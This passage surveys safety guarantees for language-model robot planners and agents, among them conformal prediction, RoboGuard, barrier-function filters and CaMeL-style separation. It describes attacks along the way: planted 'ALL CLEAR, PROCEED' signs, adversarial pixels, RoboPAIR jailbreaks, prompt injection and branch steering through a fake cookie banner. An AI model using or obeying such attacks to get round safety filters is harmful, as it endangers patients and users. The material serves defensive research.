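*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply conformal prediction to language-based planning. In its system, KnowNo, a language model receives a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If more than one option passes the threshold set by conformal prediction, the robot asks a person to choose.

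The KnowNo experiments used Google's PaLM 2 as the model, with 400 calibration scenarios per experiment and the stricter 99% version of the threshold. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one.

| Task | Target | Right plan | Asked for help | Right plan without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs | 41% |
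| Kitchen robot, one step | 85% | 87% | 67% | 62% |
| Two arms, all instructions ambiguous | 85% | 84% | 92% | not reported |

KnowNo met its targets to within a percentage point, but much of its success came from asking people for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen task, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% while requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. A worse model therefore takes more of the hospital staff's time but doesn't reduce coverage.

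The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. The kitchen robot's plans were right 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text lists the objects in the scene correctly. If a planner works from camera images, attackers can use stickers and signs to interfere with how it reads the scene, and the guarantee does not cover the resulting errors.

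### A whole run as one case

Successive frames of a delivery are not exchangeable, because each depends on the robot's earlier commands. Separate guarantees for each step would also give only a weak guarantee for the whole delivery. If each of ten steps independently had 85% coverage, all ten prediction sets would contain the right command in only about 20% of runs.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as a single case and give it the score of its worst step. A new run stays below the threshold exactly when every step does, so in 85% of runs the right option is in every set. When every set contains the right option, the robot takes only correct actions, with help where necessary. The calibration runs also consist only of correct actions, so the robot stays within the conditions that the calibration describes. Runs in which it leaves those conditions already count towards the other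 15%.

Long runs need very cautious thresholds. If misses were independent, 85% coverage over all 1,200 decisions of a ten-minute delivery would allow about one miss in 7,400 decisions. Unless the planner is almost never badly wrong, most sets would contain several commands and the robot would constantly ask for help.

### Planners from 2025 and 2026

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The system draws several possible movements from the robot's control policy and predicts the result of each with a learned simulator. One VLM describes the predicted results in words, and another chooses among them or answers "none of the above". If the conformal set contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains,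 the robot asks a person to demonstrate the movement and learns from the correction. This makes better use of people's time, but a movement can still fail if the simulator mispredicted its result.

A robot can also backtrack instead of asking. In *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot searches unfamiliar buildings for objects such as a chair or a bed, and GPT-5 Nano scores the possible directions. For each of 500 calibration searches in a simulator, *CPNav* takes the lowest step score on each successful route and uses the highest of these for calibration. Compared with the uncalibrated planner, the success rate rose by 6.2% and 12.4% (in relative terms) on two sets of simulated buildings, and by 24.9% on a physical robot.

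The guarantee is that a successful route stays among the robot's options with a probability of at least 70% in simulation and 55% on the physical robot. It does not guarantee that the robot takes that route. The figure for the physical robot relies on calibration in a simulator, so it holds only if real searches are exchangeable with simulated ones. The physical test had 24 runs, too few to check this closely.

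Other researchers apply conformal prediction to tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "reach Ward 4, and never enter the isolation room on the way". Jun Wang, Yiannis Kantaros and colleagues proposed a conformal planner for such tasks in 2023. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes language models specifically for conformal planning. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies conformal prediction to an earlier step, translating an ordinary instruction into a formula. If two formulas remain in the prediction set, the instruction was ambiguous or the translation is uncertain, and the robot can ask for clarification before it moves.

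*Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) instead learns formulas from successful and failed movements of a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm must put block A and then block B into a basket without crossing a barrier. The method uses only the gripper's position and discards the images, so its guarantee does not depend on perception. However, its formulas cannot refer to anything that appears only in the images, such as a person.

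### Average coverage and coverage in a given situation

Conformal prediction replaces the "for every s in S" in the general formula for a guarantee with an average over situations, which can hide dangerous failures concentrated in one kind of situation. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets are always right for the large group and always wrong for the small one, coverage is 90%. In the hospital, a person might be close to the robot in 10% of frames. The sets could miss the right command in all of those frames and still have 85.5% coverage if they contained it in 95% of the others.

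Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual input. But the hospital can calibrate separately for each command. If it sets the threshold for "stop" using 400 frames in which "stop" was right, "stop" will be in the set for at least 85% of future frames that call for it. This is a much better guarantee for a robot among patients, and the robot does not have to know in advance which frames call for "stop". But the 85% is still an average over all such frames, so the misses could all involve nurses in pale uniforms.

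### Why a planted sign breaks the guarantee

Now suppose somebody tapes "ALL CLEAR, PROCEED" to the wall at the junction, and the planner gives "forward" a probability of 97% and every other command 1%. The score of "stop" rises to 0.99, above the threshold of 0.78, and the set contains only "forward". The robot treats a set with one command as safe to act on, so it drives on without asking. If every junction where the robot should stop had such a sign, coverage at those junctions could fall to zero.

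The guarantee fails even though the attacker has not changed the calibration data, the threshold or the planner. The new frame is not exchangeable with the calibration frames, so its score is not equally likely to have any of the 401 ranks. Adding frames with hostile signs to the calibration data would help only if future attackers used similar signs, and an attacker can keep changing a sign's wording or colours until it works.

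Small pixel changes have the same effect. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated image classifiers for 90% coverage, then attacked the test images with changes of ℓ2 norm at most 0.125 (0.25 for ImageNet). Coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. An attacker may also try to enlarge the prediction sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes them as large as possible, which would make the delivery robot keep asking for help.

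### Restoring coverage with a borrowed bound

Gendler and colleagues restore the guarantee with randomized smoothing. They average each score over many noisy copies of the image and convert the average with Φ⁻¹, as in the formula for the certified radius. An ℓ2 change of size r can raise the converted score by at most r/σ, so the robot raises its threshold by the same amount. If the right command scores at or below the old threshold on the clean frame, it also scores at or below the new one on the altered frame, so coverage is at least as high as before.

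The sets grow as a result. Suppose the earlier probabilities and threshold were averages over noisy copies with σ = 0.5. The threshold of 0.78 converts to 0.77. To cover changes of up to 0.25, the robot raises it to 1.27, which admits every command with a probability of at least 10%, so "forward" joins "stop" and "left". To cover changes of up to 0.5, it has to admit commands with a probability as low as 4%. The set then contains all four commands, so the guarantee still holds but the set doesn't help the robot choose between them.

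The same correction works for whole runs, because if an attacker can change each frame by at most r, the score of the worst step also rises by at most r/σ.

The original proof wrongly treated the average over noisy copies as exact, although a computer can only estimate it from a sample. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) added a correction, but *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that the corrected method often produces sets that contain every answer. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes two techniques that came with the correction to shrink the sets, one applied during training and the other afterwards.

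Early methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to produce acceptably small sets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduced this to about 200, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced it to one. They add noise once to every calibration image and once to each new image, and apply the smoothing bound to the coverage itself. If coverage is 1 − ε without an attack, it is at least

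Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − r/σ)

under any ℓ2 change of size r. To keep 85% under attack, the hospital calibrates for a higher level. The table shows the result for 400 cases and σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 change | Coverage guaranteed by the 341st score | Level needed to keep 85% | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 341st smallest score |
| 0.25 | 70% | 93.8% | 377th |
| 0.5 | 51% | 97.9% | 393rd |
| 1 | 17% | 99.9% | none, so every command stays in the set |

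Using one copy per image is fast enough for a robot. With a large image model on an H100 graphics card, processing 1,000 ImageNet photographs took 33 seconds with one copy each and 71 minutes with 128. However, the sets vary more from one random draw to the next when only one copy is used. The robot must also draw new noise for every frame, because an attacker who knew the noise could break the guarantee.

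Zargarbashi and colleagues also made masks showing where a pedestrian might be in street scenes, while limiting the average share of pedestrian pixels missed to 15%. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the average image. The ordinary mask covered 18.9%, and a mask robust to tiny ℓ2 changes of 0.06 covered 25.2%. A car that had to avoid a quarter of every image would have few routes left.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* replaces smoothing with bounds from neural network verifiers, and *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gets its bounds from networks with a known Lipschitz constant. The second method can also calculate, for every attack size at once, how far the coverage of ordinary prediction sets may fall. Both methods run the network only once per image, but they have worked with attack radii about a tenth as large as those of smoothing.

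Calibration can also reduce the computation needed for ordinary robustness certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a quick test and uses calibration data to limit how often the test approves an answer that an attack has changed. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, the test approved 56% of images after one run of the network, while full smoothing certified 70% after 1,950 runs. Both run counts exclude the 50 runs used to choose the answer. The 5% limit is again an average, so a particular approval may be wrong.

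### The attacker's limit is still an assumption

Gendler and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on knowing the ℓ2 limit of the attack. With σ = 0.5, extending the guarantee to an attack of 4/255 on every value of the robot's frame would raise the threshold by more than 12 standard deviations, so every prediction set would contain all four commands. Extending it to a sticker attack would raise the threshold further.

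The clean frame must also be exchangeable with the calibration frames. An attacker who chooses when to act can violate this condition without exceeding the pixel limit. If the sets miss the right command in 15% of situations and the attacker can recognise those situations, the attacker can wait for one or steer the robot into one.

A bound for stickers could replace the smoothing bound. The hospital would score each calibration frame under all 36 masks from double masking, keep the worst score for each frame, and set the threshold from these scores. In operation, the robot would keep every command that passes under at least one mask. One mask always hides the sticker, so the right command stays in the set as often as it would without an attack. But the robot would also keep any command that looks right when a mask covers a real stop sign, and the guarantee would still not cover a message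 on a banner larger than the masks.

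## Can checks outside the model give the guarantee instead?

Certificates and calibration both concern the planner's own answers. Engineers can instead put a safety filter, a separate component that blocks or corrects dangerous commands, between the planner and the wheels. They then only have to prove that the filter works.

For the delivery robot, that proof has four cases in each situation, one for each command the planner could output. The proof holds whether a wrong "forward" came from a sticker, a printed sign or an ordinary mistake, so the planner can have any size and design. Ammann and Omohundro had this kind of check in mind when they defended Guaranteed Safe AI. But the filter also needs facts about the corridor, which it gets from sensors and often from other learned models.

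### Rules about sequences of steps

Some filters check a whole plan against rules in temporal logic before the robot starts. A formula in linear temporal logic is true or false of a whole sequence of steps. Here are two rules for the delivery robot:

- G ¬isolation: at every step (G, "always"), the robot is not (¬) in the isolation room.
- ¬ward U confirmed: the robot stays out of Ward 4 until (U) a nurse has confirmed the delivery. This formula also requires that the confirmation comes at some point.

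The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) also covers signal temporal logic, which handles continuous quantities and can express the hospital's speed limit near people.

A program can turn such a formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states. The automaton for the second rule has three states, "waiting", "cleared" and "broken". It starts in "waiting" and reads the plan one step at a time. If the plan is "go to the junction, enter Ward 4, ask the nurse", the second step moves the automaton to "broken" and the filter rejects the plan. This check takes almost no computation, and its result is correct regardless of who or what wrote the plan.

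### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check, called RoboGuard, for robots whose planner is a language model. The designer writes general rules in ordinary language, such as not harming anyone. While the robot runs, a second language model translates these rules into formulas about the places and objects on the robot's current map. This translator never receives the user's instructions, so a hostile instruction cannot influence it directly. An automaton then checks the proposed plan against the formulas. If the plan fails, the robot follows the safety formulas alone.

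Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last stage always outputs a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever plan it receives. They tested the whole system, with a planner based on GPT-4o, on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. They used ten wordings of each behaviour in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wordings the planner will not refuse. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

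| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to its internal state and the map | not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a physical wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. With only 35 trials, though, its true success rate against RoboGuard could be as high as about 8%.

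The theorem holds even in the trials where RoboGuard failed, because the failures came from the translator producing the wrong formulas. Some trials required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the translator from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the same weakness in other systems that translate language into logic, where the planner "will faithfully optimize for the wrong task" after a wrong translation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether they had the right meaning.

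The hospital could avoid the translation by having engineers write the formulas. Each formula would still refer to facts that RoboGuard takes from its map, such as whether a person is in the corridor. In one physical test, RoboGuard had no rule about a person until the robot's mapping system had detected a person. A sticker that hides the nurse from that system would therefore remove the rule that protects the nurse. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. Their attacks altered only instructions, so the low rates in the table do not apply to altered images.

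Rules about places are easier to protect because the robot can use a floor plan, wheel sensors and a laser scanner, without the VLM, to check that it is outside the isolation room. *From Language to Logic* (2026) notes that temporal-logic methods typically use fixed labels for regions like this room, and do not connect their formulas to whatever a camera might show.

### A language model as the judge

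Nobody can write a formula for every kind of harm. A plan might have a robot pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and, many harmless steps later, serve coffee in it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge such plans directly. It first removes objects that the plan does not involve from the scene description. The language model then assesses one action at a time, and the system updates the description after each.

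One test of language models as plan judges inserted harmful behaviour into household plans from a simulator. When the models read each plan as a whole, Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful plans, while Phi-4 caught only 50.7%. Judging step by step helped Phi-4 and other weak judges. But with Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, partly because it treated harmless steps, such as approaching a bin, as suspicious. In a hospital, most alarms could be false because nearly all plans are harmless.

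These rates come from one collection of plans. An attacker who can try many plans will look for the ones the judge misses, and no theorem limits how many there are. The judge also relies on a correct description of the scene, as RoboGuard relies on its map. Like the judge, RoboGuard's translator is a language model that has no proof of correctness, but it outputs formulas that engineers can inspect and correct, and RoboGuard's proof covers the steps that follow.

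### Correcting the motion

A VLA outputs small movements many times a second, so there is no written plan to check. Engineers can filter the movements with a control barrier function, h, which gives every state a number. The number is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. For a robot that moves in steps, *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) gives the condition as

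h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

with γ between 0 and 1. If h starts above zero and every step meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

Suppose h is the gap between a robot's gripper and a glass, currently 8 centimetres, and γ is one half. The next movement must then leave a gap of at least 4 centimetres. If the VLA's action would bring the gripper 6 centimetres closer, the filter reduces the movement towards the glass to 4 centimetres and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. In general, the filter outputs the permitted action closest to the original one.

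Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a filter, AEGIS, to π0.5, a successor to π0. AEGIS has to locate an obstacle before it can calculate h, which takes several steps:

1. A VLM reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the single most critical obstacle.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth measurements give the positions of points on its surface.
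3. A program discards outlying points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper.
4. The filter corrects each action so that the two ellipsoids never touch.

The last step provably keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle, as long as AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper.

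Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs, with everyday objects near the target or in the arm's path. The share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then hid its target. But success on long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that a detour can bring the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, where it may behave erratically. The correction took 0.36 milliseconds per step.

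Collisions therefore still happened in nearly a third of the runs, with no attacker involved. Hu and colleagues attribute them to perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. Their procedure also discards the 20% of points furthest from the obstacle's centre, so the ellipsoid may not cover the ends of a long object. This makes the theorem's assumption hard to satisfy. Later proposals, including *VLPSA* (2026) and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), extend filtering to more of the robot's body.

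An attacker could target the VLM in the first step. If a sign or sticker makes the VLM name the wrong object, the real obstacle gets no barrier. The filter will still work as designed, but it will keep the arm away from a harmless object instead.

### A braking rule with a margin for error

The delivery robot's barrier function has to include its speed, because a fast robot close to a person may have no safe command left. A robot moving at speed v with a deceleration of a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4/4 = 1 metre. If a nurse is standing still at distance d, a suitable barrier function is

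h = d − v²/4.

While h is positive, the filter lets the planner's commands through. When h reaches zero, it applies the brakes.

If the robot may misjudge the distance by up to 0.3 metres, the filter must brake when the measured distance is 1.3 metres. The true distance is then at least 1 metre, so the robot stops in time. This holds even if a sign reading "ALL CLEAR, PROCEED" makes the planner output "forward" at every step. A filter with a correct distance measurement would also have stopped the robotic car that obeyed such signs in the CHAI experiments.

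Suppose a manipulation makes the nurse appear 0.8 metres further away. The filter brakes at a measured distance of 1.3 metres, when the true distance is 0.5 metres, and the robot hits the nurse at √(4 − 4 × 0.5), or about 1.4 metres per second. The brakes and the formula worked as designed, but the error was larger than the 0.3 metres assumed in the proof. That limit is a perception contract, and tests on ordinary frames cannot show that it holds against an attacker.

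The calculation assumes that the robot brakes immediately, and other assumptions can require longer distances. If the filter checked the distance only twice a second, as often as the planner makes a decision, the robot could travel another metre before braking. If the nurse may walk towards the robot at up to 2 metres per second, the robot needs another 2 metres because it takes a second to stop. A robot that kept all these margins would have to drive slowly in a busy corridor.

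### Independent sensors

One option is to add a sensor that the manipulation does not affect, such as a laser scanner. If the filter always uses the shorter of the camera's and scanner's distance estimates, an overestimate from one does no harm as long as the other is right. The proof then needs only one of the two estimates to be within 0.3 metres of the true distance at every moment. However, an attacker can stop the robot by making either estimate too short.

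The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors fail together. If each were wrong once in 1,000 measurements, independently of the other, both would be wrong at the same time only once in a million. But an attacker may target both at once, and some objects, such as glass doors, are difficult for both. Designers therefore have to justify assuming that failures are independent for the particular sensors and attackers involved.

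A second neural network that receives the same image is much less independent. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested this with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A second VLM checked the first one's answers, and in some tests it could also read the web page's code. Altered pixels in an advertising banner got past this check, even at a strict setting that caused many false alarms. Because the attacker controlled part of the page that both models read, the result is a reason for caution about duplicate cameras and models, but only weak evidence about laser scanners.

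Range sensors also protect only rules about distance and position. They cannot tell whether a bottle contains bleach.

### Separating orders from scenery

CaMeL, a design for software agents that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the user's orders apart from the content that the agent reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program that sets out the actions and the conditions for taking them.
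2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value, such as an address. This model cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each action, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

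An instruction hidden in an email cannot add an action, because the model that reads the email cannot change the program. But the email can still change a value the program uses. If the program sends a report to "the address in Bob's email", a tampered email can supply the attacker's address, and then only the policy can prevent the leak. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that the quarantined model remains open to injection.

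Both models in CaMeL are learned, while the interpreter and the policies are conventional software that engineers can analyse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that the protection also assumes the request can be trusted. The protection would not help against an altered delivery order.

The original version of CaMeL had no formal proof, and Nikolaou and colleagues add one for rules about the whole program. They convert the program into a finite set of states. Before the agent acts, a model checker examines every path through those states to test whether the program follows rules written in temporal logic. In a test of seven deliberately unsafe plans, the model checker caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL's own policies caught one. The method works only for rules that can be checked from the program's text. It could reproduce 22 of 28 existing CaMeL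 policies, and the other six depended on facts known only while the program runs.

Dongol's machine-checked proofs also cover agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. One theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could use, at the latest when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives one back, the agent leaks nothing that the uninjected reference agent would not leak. (The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single action, at a moment that does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.)

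The fence would be hard to use on the delivery robot. The robot's first camera frame is already untrusted content, so the fence would have to withdraw the robot's ability to drive before the delivery began. Dongol also limits the proofs to information leaks, so they don't cover attacks that could injure a patient by making the robot act without leaking anything.

### The cost in completed tasks

Separation prevents agents from completing some harmless tasks. Most measurements use AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Tallam and Miller quote an early completion rate of 67% for CaMeL, but later tests with other models and software found lower rates. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed 49 of 97 tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. The SecureClaw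 system, which is less restrictive, completed 59.

Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model plans without seeing any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the model must write the code to process that output in advance, so developers first have to document the output's format. The policies also block legitimate actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the policies switched off. Switching the policies on stopped every attack but caused task completion to collapse.

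Better policies may recover much of this. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies within one system. The agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under a policy that forbids any important action once the agent has read untrusted text, and 62.5% under one that tracks where each piece of data came from. The attack success rates were nearly the same, at 0.6% and 0.9%.

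### Agents that act on screens

An agent that clicks on web pages is more like a robot, because its next action depends on what appears. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write a program with a branch for every situation it can anticipate. A quarantined VLM describes the screen, and a fixed check selects the branch by testing conditions such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks.

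Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected agent completed 62 by that standard but only 31 on the first attempt. The first-attempt count matters more for robots, because later attempts may not undo a mistake such as spilling a patient's medicine.

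The program rules out new actions, but an attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The agent followed its ordinary routine for closing such banners and landed on the attacker's website. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), such attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with separated planning, so separation alone hardly helped.

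The proposed remedy, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent looks at the screen. A branch may contact only certain websites, perform certain operations and send certain values, and software outside the models blocks everything else. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the main test and kept 97% of plain separation's task completion. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the agent's action broke COBRA's limits, so it could not detect limits that were too loose. On a separate set of 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% within COBRA.

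COBRA also cannot enforce a limit on a value that appears only on the screen. If a shop's order form sends the item number but not the price, COBRA has to read the price from the page, where an attacker's text may imitate it. The delivery robot has the same problem with its distance to the nurse, which no order or floor plan contains.

### Why the robot cannot ignore what it sees

Complete separation would mean that the robot gives the same commands whatever its camera shows. No sign or sticker could then change what it does, but it also wouldn't stop for a nurse in its path. If one view makes the robot stop and another makes it go, anyone who can replace the first view with the second can make it go.

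Separation can still limit what the attacker gains. Suppose the robot's program asks two yes-or-no questions, "Is anyone in the way at the junction?" and "Does the sign by the door read Ward 4?" The robot can then take four paths. An attacker who controls both answers can choose among those four but cannot add a fifth, such as a trip to the isolation room. The protection weakens as the program asks more questions, since 40 independent yes-or-no questions allow about a trillion paths.

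The designers then have to make every path acceptable even when the answers are wrong. If the answer about the sign is wrong, the robot could take the box to the wrong room, but it can guard against that by checking its position on a floor plan. If the answer about the junction is wrong, the robot could head towards the nurse, and the braking rule has to stop it using a distance that the attacker has not falsified.

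Most vision-language planners choose each step after looking at the latest frame instead of following a fixed program. This makes them useful in unfamiliar places. Dongol's proofs exclude such agents, because without a plan made in advance there is no uninjected reference agent to compare them with.
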